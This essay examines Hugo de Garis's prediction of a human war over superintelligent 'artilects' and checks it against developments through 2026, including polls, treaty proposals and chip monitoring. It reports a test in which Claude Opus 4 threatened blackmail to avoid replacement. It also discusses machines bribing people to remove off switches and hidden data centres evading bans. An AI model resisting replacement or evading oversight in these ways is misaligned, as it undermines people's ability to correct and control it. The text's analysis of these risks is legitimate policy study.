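# Hugo de Garis's prediction that "species dominance" would become the main issue of world politics

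## What de Garis predicted, and why he thought the question would divide the world

Hugo de Garis is an Australian AI researcher who has argued since 1989 that the main question of 21st-century politics will be whether humans should build machines far more intelligent than themselves. He calls such a machine an "artilect", from "artificial intellect", though the usual word today is superintelligence. He calls the question "species dominance" because the answer will decide whether humans or machines are the most powerful species on Earth. He expects humanity to split over it, leading to a war among humans that kills billions.

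De Garis spent his working life on the technology he warns about. After degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics and some years in the computer industry, he took a doctorate in AI in Brussels and set out to build what he called artificial brains, first in Japan, where he stayed eight years, then in Belgium, the United States and China. In 2008 he was directing a "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen University, with 3 million yuan and four years to join 15,000 small neural networks into one system. His forecasts about his own machines were far too optimistic. In 1993 he announced that he would have a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. In 2001 his special-purpose computer could handle about 75 million, and he conceded in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001) that he still had no artificial brain to show.

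### The claim from 1989 to 2025

De Garis first published the prediction in the summer of 1989, in the *AI Magazine* article *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989). He estimated that it would take one human generation to build computers with as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and a second for researchers to learn to use them in brainlike ways. The main issue in world politics would then be who or what should be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference on the subject. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), an essay from the spring of 1989, presented the problem to moral philosophers and named the two sides "Cosmists" and "Terras". By 1997 "Terras" had become "Terrans", the name used in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), an online summary of an interview that de Garis gave to *Wired*.

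A second version of the book manuscript dates from 2001, and the published edition came out in 2005. De Garis then cut the argument down to eleven pages for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis. That paper, *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2008), described a third camp, the "Cyborgs", alongside the other two. In a 2025 talk he said more bluntly that humanity must either accept second place or ban artilects worldwide, a choice that leaves out the Cyborgs.

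Cosmists want artilects built and accept the risk that artilects will destroy humanity. De Garis explains their feeling with a story. A visitor with godlike powers comes to Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into multicellular life, which means there will be no plants, no animals and no Beethoven. The rise of larger creatures was bad for the bacteria, but the Cosmist says that if preventing it would have been a tragedy, so would stopping evolution at the human level. In a short essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis calls this outlook a religion compatible with modern science.

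Terrans oppose building artilects because of that same risk. They compare humanity's position to that of a mosquito, which people swat without a thought despite its astonishing natural engineering. Cyborgs, or "Cyborgists", want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. The names "Cosmist" and "Terran" are not neutral, since the first suggests the universe and the second a provincial attachment to one planet. De Garis tells readers who suspect a bias that they are right.

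### "Who should own capital?"

De Garis compares the dispute over species dominance with the question that, in his view, organised the politics of the 19th and 20th centuries, "Who should own capital?" Opposed answers produced rival capitalist and communist camps, and eventually the Cold War. He says species dominance will divide people more bitterly because survival, rather than property, will be at stake.

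The comparison with the dispute over who should own capital shows what it means for an issue to dominate world politics. Parties formed around the rival answers and took their names from them. States chose their allies largely by the answer they had adopted, and people fought over it in revolutions, civil wars, and the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Climate change matters enormously but falls short of this standard, because it has produced green parties but no military alliance based on a view about emissions. So a prediction that species dominance will be the main issue of world politics is a prediction about parties, alliances and fighting, and surveys showing that many people are anxious about AI would not be enough to confirm it.

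De Garis's own scenario only partly meets this standard. He expects Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg parties, and he certainly expects fighting, but it is harder to find states aligning over the artilect question in his account. The great rivalry he describes is between the United States and China, and it comes from the older quarrel between democracy and one-party rule. That rivalry drives both defence ministries to build cleverer weapons, which puts both of them on the Cosmist side. The artilect question would then divide each country internally while alliances continued to depend on something else, whereas the dispute over capital divided countries both internally and from one another.

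### How much more intelligent?

Much of the heat in the argument comes from a calculation. De Garis gives the human brain 10^11 neurons, each connected to about 10^4 others, with each connection carrying at most 10 bits a second:

10^11 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^16 bits a second.

To estimate the machine's capacity, he extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, to the point where a single atom stores a single bit. An object that fits in the hand contains roughly 10^24 atoms. If each atom can switch in a femtosecond (10^-15 of a second), the object performs about 10^39 switches a second. The 2001 manuscript gives that figure, while the Memphis paper gives 10^40 for the handheld object and 10^52 for a machine the size of an asteroid. The Memphis figures are a trillion trillion (10^24) and a trillion trillion trillion (10^36) times the brain's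 10^16.

Circuits packed that densely would explode from their own heat if they worked like present chips, which give off heat whenever they erase information. He therefore assumes "reversible" computing, in which circuits erase nothing and so, in principle, need not heat up. He also expects artilects to be quantum computers, and he calls his numbers far too small because a register of N quantum bits can hold 2^N states at once. This overstates the gain, since a measurement returns only one of those states and quantum computers have a known advantage only on some kinds of problem.

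The ratio of 10^24 compares rates of switching, but de Garis repeatedly reads it as a ratio of intelligence. His own paper contains a counterexample. He wrote that the best supercomputers of 2008 were close to the brain's 10^16 bits a second but "far from being intelligent by human standards".

Colleagues had accused de Garis of assuming that enough memory and speed would produce a mind, and he concedes the general point. He also says he is open to the physicist Roger Penrose's view that a conscious, intelligent machine needs more than computation. But he argues that nature assembles intelligent, conscious beings out of molecules, so it can be done, and scientists will sooner or later learn to copy the method using principles from neuroscience. That is a fair argument that a machine could equal a human being, but it gives no reason to think that intelligence keeps rising in step with the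 number of atoms.

As part of the calculation, de Garis expected storage to reach one bit per atom by about 2020. That did not happen. Nothing outside the laboratory stores data that way, and the hand-held device he had in mind would replace some sixty billion two-terabyte drives. The missed date does limited damage to his political argument, because a machine with a modest but decisive lead would frighten people just as much. The size of the ratio does matter to how the Cosmists value an artilect and to his case against the Cyborgs.

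### Why he saw no room for compromise

Most rich countries reached a compromise in the dispute over capital. They combined private firms, public services and taxes, and argued about the proportions. De Garis thinks no such compromise is possible over artilects, because humanity either builds them or does not.

Terrans, as he describes them, accept no risk of extermination, and the only way to have no risk is never to build artilects. Some simple algebra (not his) shows why this leads to deadlock. If p is the probability that artilects exterminate humanity, L the loss if they do, and G the value of having artilects, then building them is worthwhile when G is greater than p × L. Terrans set no limit on L, so they reject any p above zero. The hardest Cosmists in his account value one artilect as much as "a trillion trillion human beings", and with a G of that size building artilects is worthwhile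 even if extinction is certain. The two sides could therefore agree exactly on p and still go to war. The figure of a trillion trillion appeared earlier as the ratio of bit rates for the hand-held machine, and here it seems to have become a ratio of moral worth without any argument for the change.

De Garis admits that he drew the camps in black and white "for dramatic effect", and that people's real sympathies will spread smoothly between them. He still insists that a yes-or-no decision must come. But the ban his Terrans want applies to machines above a certain level of intelligence, and people can bargain over that level, as they can over who inspects the laboratories and how long the ban lasts. The demand for zero risk also doesn't match how people treat other dangers. De Garis himself thought a nuclear holocaust still possible, and most voters have lived with that possibility for decades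 and have not killed the people who design the weapons.

He would answer that nuclear weapons have no minds and that artilects cannot be predicted. The argument for unpredictability is the best-developed part of his case, and it comes from his own laboratory work. For his doctorate he worked with networks of 16 artificial neurons, each connected to itself and all the others, for a total of 256 connections. Eight binary digits set the strength of each connection, so a string of 2,048 digits described a whole network. He generated 100 random strings, built the network each one described, used it to move a pair of simulated stick legs, and measured how far the legs walked. He kept the strings that produced the longest walks, copied them with random changes, swapped segments between pairs, and ran the test again. After hundreds of rounds the legs walked quite well. The engineer had selected the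 networks by their results and usually did not know how they achieved them.

De Garis believed that only this "evolutionary engineering" could produce anything as complex as a brain, which has about a quadrillion connections. Nobody could then work out a machine's attitude to human beings from its circuits, or honestly estimate p. He also rejected the usual remedies. Built-in rules like those of the novelist Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots cannot harm people, would not survive random changes to the circuits, and a clever enough machine could delete them. An off switch might work on an isolated machine but not on a network that the economy depended on, and any machine that knew about the switch would have a motive to bribe somebody to remove it. Factory tests would come too late, since a machine above the human level would already be dangerous during the test.

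Developers today train neural networks with small calculated corrections instead of random mutation, but the result is still a working system that nobody designed line by line. The premise therefore still applies, though it is less clear how much follows from it. People predict dogs and colleagues fairly well without inspecting their neurons, and de Garis allows that engineers can build up similar experience with an artificial brain. That experience does not guarantee how a machine unlike any before it will behave. A Terran who demands certainty would consider this a decisive objection, while someone willing to accept a low risk would see it as a reason to go slowly and test a great deal.

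De Garis's definition of an artilect also supports his claim that nobody could control one. In the 1990 essay he accepted that people would build machines with real intelligence that remained totally obedient, but he reserved the word "artilect" for machines that experiment on their own structure. If artilects are beyond control by definition, the open question is whether anyone has to build them, or whether obedient machines would satisfy most of the demand. Building only obedient machines looks very much like a middle position, and he had described it himself.

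Readers of his early essays often suggested that people could avoid the conflict by turning themselves into artilects step by step, which would leave no humans to feel threatened. De Garis calls this naive, because it works only if everyone changes at the same pace. Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* reports that he expects a sizable part of humanity to refuse. He argues that for those people a Cyborg is no compromise, because so little of it would be human. A few cubic centimetres of atomic-scale circuitry would add 10^39 bits a second to a brain that runs at 10^16, making the human share of the combined mind about one part in 10^23. Even a cubic millimetre, in a single injection, would leave an "artilect in human disguise". He asks the reader to imagine a mother who has this done to her newborn child and finds that she has, in effect, lost it. Cyborgs who pass for human would make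 the Terrans more suspicious.

Many people would very likely refuse enhancement. The rest of the argument depends on how large the jump in ability would be, and therefore on the failed forecast about atoms. If implants improved memory or attention by a few per cent a year, the enhanced and the unenhanced would remain recognisably the same kind of creature for a long time, and their quarrel about fairness and access would resemble the old one about capital. De Garis grants part of this. He says that while machines are still small, the human and artificial shares of a Cyborg might be comparable, and he finds a future in which everyone converts "harder to judge" than his other peaceful scenarios. By his own account, he left the Cyborgs out as a main camp in 2001 partly to keep the story simple.

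### Which side he is on

De Garis writes in the manuscript, "So publicly I'm Terran," and then, "Privately I'm Cosmist." By "publicly Terran" he means only that he wanted to raise the alarm. He made little secret of being a Cosmist, since he says so in a book meant for the general public and had said as much before. An old version of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* quotes him in the *New York Times Magazine* of August 1999 as saying that humans should not stand in the way of a higher form of evolution. He had avoided taking a side for about ten years, until friends told him that he could not ask humanity to choose and decline to choose himself.

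Critics called him a hypocrite for continuing to build what he feared. He replied that others would build it if he stopped, that human-level machines were decades away, and that useful robots would come first and free people from dull and dangerous work. He also gave a more basic reason, which was that he wanted artilects to exist. He asked himself whether he would go on if he knew for certain that billions of people would die as a result. He wrote that the "cold Cosmist side" of him would push ahead while the rest of him found the idea repulsive, and he supposed he would have to learn to live with the dilemma.

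De Garis was torn over the question himself. He took this as a sign of what was coming and expected billions of people to feel the same conflict. When he asked audiences at his talks to vote, they split about evenly, but he noticed that many of the voters were as torn as he was. This ambivalence could equally be evidence against his prediction, because people who partly agree with the other side seem unlikely to join a war to exterminate it.

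## How he expected public fear to produce a ban, and what has happened so far

De Garis expected events to frighten undecided people, slowly at first, until most of them demanded a limit on machine intelligence. In his fullest scenario, the ban comes before the war and helps cause it, so the steps leading up to the ban are the part of the prediction that people can already check.

### From talking computers to a United Nations ban

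De Garis expected researchers to give the first warning, because they work a decade or more ahead of what the public sees. He expected intellectuals to take up the subject between 2000 and 2010, and almost everyone else to dismiss it as science fiction. He also thought people would stop listening if they heard the same warning year after year and nothing happened, so the timing would depend on how quickly engineers could build cleverer machines.

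In de Garis's scenario, the public meets intelligent machines at home. Companies sell cleaning robots, teaching machines and conversational computers he called "talkies", which lonely people buy for companionship. The first talkies understand about as much as a small child, and their owners joke about them. A few years later, new models speak much better, and after several such improvements people start to ask, "Just how smart will they let these machines get?" Priests raise the question in sermons. National politicians take it up once it is popular, and governments appoint advisory boards, which repeat the researchers' warnings in milder language.

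De Garis expected that most people would still do nothing. He thought humans so adaptable that a constant threat loses its force, and he expected the public to tolerate clever machines as long as the machines hurt nobody. He predicted that violence would begin with a few extremists, who would sabotage companies and drive researchers to hire bodyguards. In the 2008 paper, Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg parties form first, then arsonists attack robot factories and assassins kill the heads of the companies. He told Vice that extremists on both sides would take matters into their own hands.

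De Garis expected the majority to turn against increasingly intelligent machines after one did serious harm. He relied on Murphy's law, reasoning that once machines are clever enough to do something really wrong, one of them eventually will. He doubted that this would happen in a home, because manufacturers would test household robots thoroughly and make them too weak to injure anyone, though a malicious one could still poison the drinks. His other candidates included runaway soldier robots, a stock-market shock that puts millions out of work, and a network of machines that blackmails its programmers for more hardware. He expected greater damage to increase public demand for a limit. The United Nations would then try to ban machines above the level of intelligence that people consider safe, though he allowed that this might take a whole series of incidents.

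The 2008 paper leaves out both the incident and the United Nations ban. In that version, the public panics simply because machines keep getting smarter, and the assassinations are followed directly by a Terran seizure of power. The earlier version is more believable. By October 2025, OpenAI counted 800 million people using ChatGPT, its conversational AI, every week, and they were doing so without panic. If de Garis was right about how adaptable people are, rising machine intelligence won't be enough to produce a ban, and his scenario needs the disaster.

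### Why the ban would come late

De Garis called the main obstacle to a ban "creeping Cosmism". Nearly every institution wants slightly smarter computers to solve some particular problem, such as improving diagnoses at a hospital or forecasts at a bank. Nobody decides to build an artilect, and no single improvement seems worth fighting over, but the improvements add up.

Meanwhile, he expected the economy to become dependent on the industry. He predicted that brain-like computers would be worth more than a trillion dollars worldwide by 2020 and that millions of jobs would later depend on them. A politician who voted for a ban would immediately put identifiable people out of work to avoid a harm that might never come. De Garis had also met company heads at the World Economic Forum in Davos and was impressed by their egos. He did not think such men would give up their life's work to calm other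 people's fears. He expected them to make their products "warm and fuzzy" and avoid describing how intelligent later machines might become, since that would frighten customers.

De Garis was right that the industry would spend money to resist restrictions, but wrong that it would keep quiet about its goals and their dangers. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, an American political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Companies also now name superintelligence as their goal in press releases.

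The industry has also split over regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more safeguards. De Garis allowed that some company leaders might become Terrans, but he left no room for a company that pays for tighter rules while continuing to build the machines, as Anthropic has done. The two funds are fighting over who may regulate AI and how strictly, and neither is asking voters whether anyone should build an artilect.

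### How many people would want a ban?

De Garis thought only fear could overcome so much money, and his evidence about fear came mostly from his own lectures. At the end of a talk, he asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. He reports results ranging from 40/60 to 60/40, and concludes that such an even split will make the war more bitter.

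The range itself means little. If 100 people attend a talk and each is equally likely to vote either way, chance alone will put the result between 40/60 and 60/40 more than nine times in ten. The makeup of the audiences matters more. People who choose to hear a lecture on godlike machines are not a representative sample of humanity, and at least one audience had come to a university computer science department. They voted just after listening to de Garis, who finds artilects magnificent. In his question, he called them "godlike massively intelligent machines" and attributed the danger to some "highly advanced form" of them, presumably far off. Voters could not answer "later" or "only if somebody can show that it is safe".

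He did not rely on the even split. He wrote that most people would side with the Terrans under real pressure, because fear is stronger than an abstract vision. Elsewhere he put the number of Cosmists whom the Terrans would have to kill at "a few million", which is less than a tenth of one per cent of the world's population. These figures can be reconciled if people in a lecture hall vote for what they would like to see and only a few million would risk their lives for it. In that case, the votes can't be used to estimate the size of the two sides in a war.

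In polls with proper samples, people are much more cautious than enthusiastic about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The question covers everything from job applications to faked photographs, so the answers are weak evidence of what people think about species dominance.

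The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked a closer question in a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or thought nobody should ever develop it, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute wants a ban and chose the wording, so the exact percentages may be skewed. Even so, the survey shows a position that de Garis's demand for a yes or a no leaves out, which is "not until it is safe". A convincing demonstration of safety could move people who hold that position into the Cosmist camp, and a disaster could move them into the opposing one.

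### The climbing time

De Garis wrote that the reader question that made him think the most was about timing. The reader pointed out that if machines improve fast enough, they will settle the question of species dominance themselves before the two camps have finished arguing. De Garis accepted the logic and used the term "climbing time" for the period that matters, the years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the start of its explosive growth.

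De Garis thought the public and governments would need five to ten years to react seriously. If the climbing time were under five years, there would be no artilect war, but there might be a war between humans and machines, which humans would have no chance of winning. Ten years could be enough for the debate to grow into a war. He expected the climb to begin no earlier than about 2030 and to last at least ten years, probably much longer, because engineers would have to copy the human brain and neuroscientists would work out its structure gradually.

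Engineers instead trained large networks on enormous quantities of text, with little help from neuroscience, so progress in AI no longer depends on the slow work of deciphering the brain. Machine intelligence may still take a long time to rise, but de Garis's reason for expecting this no longer applies.

His lesson on exponential growth can be turned into a rough test. He asked readers to start with 0.1 and keep doubling. Ten doublings give 102.4, and ten more give 104,857.6. Suppose that people first notice the machines at around 100 and lose control of them at around 100,000. They then have ten doublings in which to act:

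climbing time = 10 × doubling time.

A thousandfold increase in AI capability takes about ten doublings. If capability doubles every year, people have ten years to react and the war de Garis predicted happens, but it probably doesn't if capability doubles every six months, which leaves them five years. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that the length of the software tasks that leading models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster from 2024. Ten doublings take just under six years at seven months each, and a little over three years at four months each. This is not a forecast, because task length is not the same thing as intelligence and the factor of a thousand is arbitrary, but it shows that a modest change in the pace of progress decides whether his scenario has time to happen.

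The starting date is also debatable. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the obvious candidate for the first talkie that impressed its owners. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. De Garis himself seems persuaded, since he is impressed by current AI and treats it much like a clever companion, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, a summary of a 2026 interview. If the climb began in 2022, his predicted start was about eight years too late, and four years of the climb have already passed. By his figures, an explosion before November 2027 would come too soon for an artilect war, while one after 2032 would leave the ten years he needs.

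Creeping Cosmism makes this harder for de Garis, because each year that the industry delays a ban leaves less of the climb in which to pass one. If the public needs ten years to organise and the companies can delay a ban for another five, the climb has to last more than fifteen years. For his prediction to hold, the industry must be strong enough to make the quarrel bitter but still lose the vote before the climb ends.

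### The steps so far

The early part of the sequence has happened, but later than de Garis predicted. He expected a vigorous debate among intellectuals by 2010, but in 2008 he conceded that most philosophers were still unaware of the issue. According to the 2012 profile in Singularity Weblog, he also expected two Hollywood films, one of them Steven Spielberg's *Robopocalypse*, to have made species dominance a mainstream subject by 2014. Spielberg shelved his film, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller in 2014, did more to publicize the subject.

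Leading researchers now give the warnings de Garis wanted from them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, fears that companies racing one another could cause human extinction by building machines with their own "preservation goals" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). The article's headline gives a period of ten years. The advisory boards exist too. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

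People have also begun to ask for a ban without waiting for a disaster. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Bengio signed it, as did Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Bannon and Rice agree on little else, so their signatures fit de Garis's idea that the question will cut across the old political divisions, though no major party has yet formed around it.

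Others want to go further. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long argued that nobody can control a superintelligence, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that "a pause is not enough" and that the ban must be permanent. He compares controlling such a machine to building a perpetual safety machine, which must never fail, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever attacks it. This is nearly the demand for zero risk that de Garis attributed to the Terrans. But Yampolskiy also says that he likes technology, and he is asking for a law.

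De Garis's Terrans are ready to kill, so the name does not suit today's campaigners. PauseAI, a protest group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems and requires its members to be non-violent. In April 2026, however, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to prosecutors, had written about the danger of AI to humanity. The attack is close to what de Garis described, since he expected the violence to start with a few extremists, some of them acting alone. But one arrest does not show that the wider campaign of sabotage and assassination he predicted has begun.

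The decisive incident has not happened, but a laboratory test has produced something much like one item on his list, the blackmail of a programmer. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, in a test scenario, often threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Newspapers covered the story for a few days, and no government proposed a limit on machine intelligence because of it.

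The United Nations has not attempted a ban either. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments to discuss the subject, but neither can forbid anything. The closest thing to a numerical limit is in European law. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model must generally assess and reduce the serious risks it poses, but may then go ahead. Lawmakers could one day turn such a threshold into an upper limit, but for now the law allows building under certain conditions, an option that de Garis's choice between building and not building leaves out.

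### Jobs, children and copyright

Most political argument about AI has little to do with which species will dominate. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios replacing them with AI. Authors and musicians have sued over the use of their work as training material. The US government restricts chip exports because it sees China as a rival. When the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws, the senators who led the opposition to the freeze talked about protecting children and performers.

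De Garis predicted that a household machine might do something terrible and that angry people would turn to their politicians. Chatbots have since caused harm, and people did turn to their politicians, but they asked for a safer product rather than a ban. Several American families have sued chatbot companies after teenagers who confided in the machines killed themselves. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires companies to remind young users that they are talking to a machine, and to have a procedure for users who speak of suicide.

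He would probably reply that such quarrels come first. When a reader told him that nuclear weapons and the loss of species were more pressing, he answered that they would matter less than the artilect by mid-century. His scenario also includes a long period in which the machines are useful and only a few extremists want to stop them. A person who loses a job to a machine, or sees a child prefer one to human friends, learns something about what machines can do and may be more willing to believe the larger warning.

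That answer is reasonable in 2026 but would be less so in 2040. It also assumes that the smaller disputes feed the larger one, when settling them could just as well reduce the anger. Strikers want guarantees and authors want payment, and a company can grant both while it continues to build AI. An author who wins a yearly fee from an AI company also gains a reason to want the company to do well. These disputes are about who profits from a new kind of capital, and so far they look more like a continuation of the old politics than a replacement for it.

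## Why he thought an international ban would fail and end in war

De Garis expected a ban on advanced machine intelligence to fail even if most governments adopted it. He thought armies would keep building smarter weapons in secret, countries that depended on exporting machines would refuse to join, and the police could not search every basement. The most committed Cosmists would continue their work wherever they could, in space if necessary, and trying to stop them would lead to war.

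### Armies and exporters

He considered military rivalry the hardest obstacle to a ban. In the 1990 essay he wrote only of "military powers" that dare not stop in case the other side builds smarter robot soldiers. By 2001 he named the United States and China. He cited the precedent of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, which shocked the United States into founding the defence research agency now called DARPA. The American military later paid for much of the country's AI research, and de Garis expected a similar fear of China to sustain that funding. He expected the rivalry to last another 20 to 50 years, until China became a democracy.

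He thought public opposition would make this research more secret without stopping it. Governments would shelter their weapons laboratories from a hostile majority, and civilian researchers would move into them for protection. Some weapons researchers would resign in fear, while the laboratories screened young applicants for Cosmist opinions, so each wave of alarm would leave the work to people who worried less about it. Something similar can happen in a company. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. But he stayed in the field, moving to Anthropic, which builds the same kind of system.

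Whether rivalry rules out a ban depends on what each government wants most. If each wants to be the only one with an artilect, no treaty will hold. If each would prefer that nobody had one, and builds only because it expects the other to, both can stop once they can check on each other. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, still enemies, agreed to scrap their medium-range land-based missiles, and they destroyed 2,692 of them under mutual inspection. The 1972 convention against biological weapons provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with an enormous germ-weapons programme. De Garis's argument fits the germ-weapons case but does not explain the missile treaty.

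The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. Fears of catastrophe put it at the top of the agenda for their September 2026 summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). They then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and to open a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue's name overstates what they agreed to. Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and says "super intelligence" instead, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese text simply says "AI".

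In November Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work. None of these commitments limits what either side may build, including more intelligent weapons, so the military momentum de Garis described remains.

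De Garis used Japan as his example of a country that might defy a ban for economic reasons. Japan has few raw materials, and it led the world in robotics when he wrote. If it obeyed a ban while Korea or China ignored it, its rivals would catch up, Japan would lose sales, and its standard of living could fall sharply. He concluded that Japan might have no choice but to resist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same problem. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

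Countries solved a similar problem with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and barred members from trading in them with non-members. Staying out therefore brought little profit, and every country eventually joined. Manufacturers also had substitutes to sell, which helped. The equivalent here would be useful machines below the permitted level of intelligence, which Japan could export.

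De Garis argues that military rivalry and Cosmist belief would together undermine a ban, but they call for different remedies. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. A treaty with inspections would remove that reason. It would not change the mind of someone who thinks building artilects is humanity's destiny, so a ban's prospects depend on how much a few believers could do by themselves.

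### Could someone build one in a basement?

De Garis feared that nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule, would let one person make an artilect at home without large or expensive equipment. Democracies would then have to spy on their own citizens. He foresaw an "artilect-witch-hunt" in which universities dismiss known Cosmists, agents watch their homes, and fanatics murder some of them. The police state he predicts depends on people being able to build artilects at home, but later in the same chapter he says that isolated individuals are unlikely to have the equipment and that the work will take a well-led organisation.

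The most capable AI currently needs large data centres. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a data centre can be before inspectors can no longer detect it, measuring size in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite pictures. One program for recognising data centres from above found every site over 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. The cooling for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

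An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps half that rate per chip. The largest known training runs have used more than 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues propose banning any new run above 10^24 operations.

| H100 chips | What an observer sees | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | A cabinet or two of computers | 4 years | 400 years |
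| 100 | A container with air conditioning | 8 months | 63 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like a hospital's | 3 weeks | 6 years |
| 10,000 | A large cooling plant | 2 days | 8 months |

A hidden container is useless for training a model at today's frontier, but its owner could use it to break the proposed limit within a year. That is a good reason for another rule in the draft, against keeping more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

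Building such a machine in a basement is becoming more realistic, however. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a machine that needs 10,000 chips today would need 100 in a little over four years and 16 in just under six. A single invention can also bring a large saving at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at that rate.

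For this reason, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they want governments to interview these people and protect whistleblowers. This is much milder than de Garis's witch-hunt, but it means watching scientists because of what they know, and Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse it. They also say that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible, so in effect they want the ban in place before enforcing it would require a police state.

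It would also be difficult to find the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips. They cannot rule out that somebody has deliberately hidden a site of that size or larger. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors can control only the chips they know about. A small secret data centre could therefore train models using methods its owners had also developed in secret.

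New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory those processors need. Two of those three are Korean, so the country de Garis cast as a defector from a ban could now help stop a defector. The American controls on chip exports to China, in force since October 2022, rely on this supply chain. But they also give China a strong reason to build its own, which would be harder to monitor under a future treaty.

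Controls on chips also come too late for models that developers have already released. Anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained network of an "open-weight" model. DeepSeek-R1, from China, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took four or five times as many operations to train as Scher and colleagues would permit. Training them required a large cluster, but gpt-oss-120B runs on a single H100, and no government can recall the copies. If a developer released a dangerous model this way, police would have to search for files small enough to fit on a memory stick.

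### Exile

In the 2001 version of his scenario, de Garis expected the ban to spread before it failed. Countries that refused it would suffer embargoes and further accidents until every government had adopted Terran policies. This is hard to reconcile with his military argument that neither the United States nor China would dare stop while the other might continue. A few more accidents seem unlikely to persuade both of them, especially when their weapons laboratories are secret.

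De Garis expected that under a ban the Cosmists would work in secret or move to poor countries with lax policing, and finally go into space. In 1990 he had suggested emigration to a distant planet as a possible way out of the conflict. In the manuscript, however, emigration leads to war because the Terrans believe that artilects could return from any distance.

De Garis imagines that the Cosmist leaders form a secret society and settle a few hundred people on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order. The leaders slip truth drugs to recruits to test their loyalty. The colonists work on artilects and on a weapon, perhaps a plague of microscopic machines that destroys human brains or eats every plant on Earth. When the Terrans discover the colony and threaten to destroy it, the Cosmists reveal the weapon. De Garis compares the result to the nuclear balance of terror, then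 continues, "Imagine now that a war does break out." He gives no reason why it would, although the nuclear balance lasted for decades without a nuclear war.

The colony also depends on machines that can assemble anything atom by atom, which de Garis expected by 2020 to 2030. Without them, a few hundred people on an asteroid could not reproduce the work of ASML and TSMC and would have to bring their chips from Earth. For the foreseeable future, a Cosmist trying to evade a ban would do much better in a country with a lax government and reliable electricity.

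### Striking first

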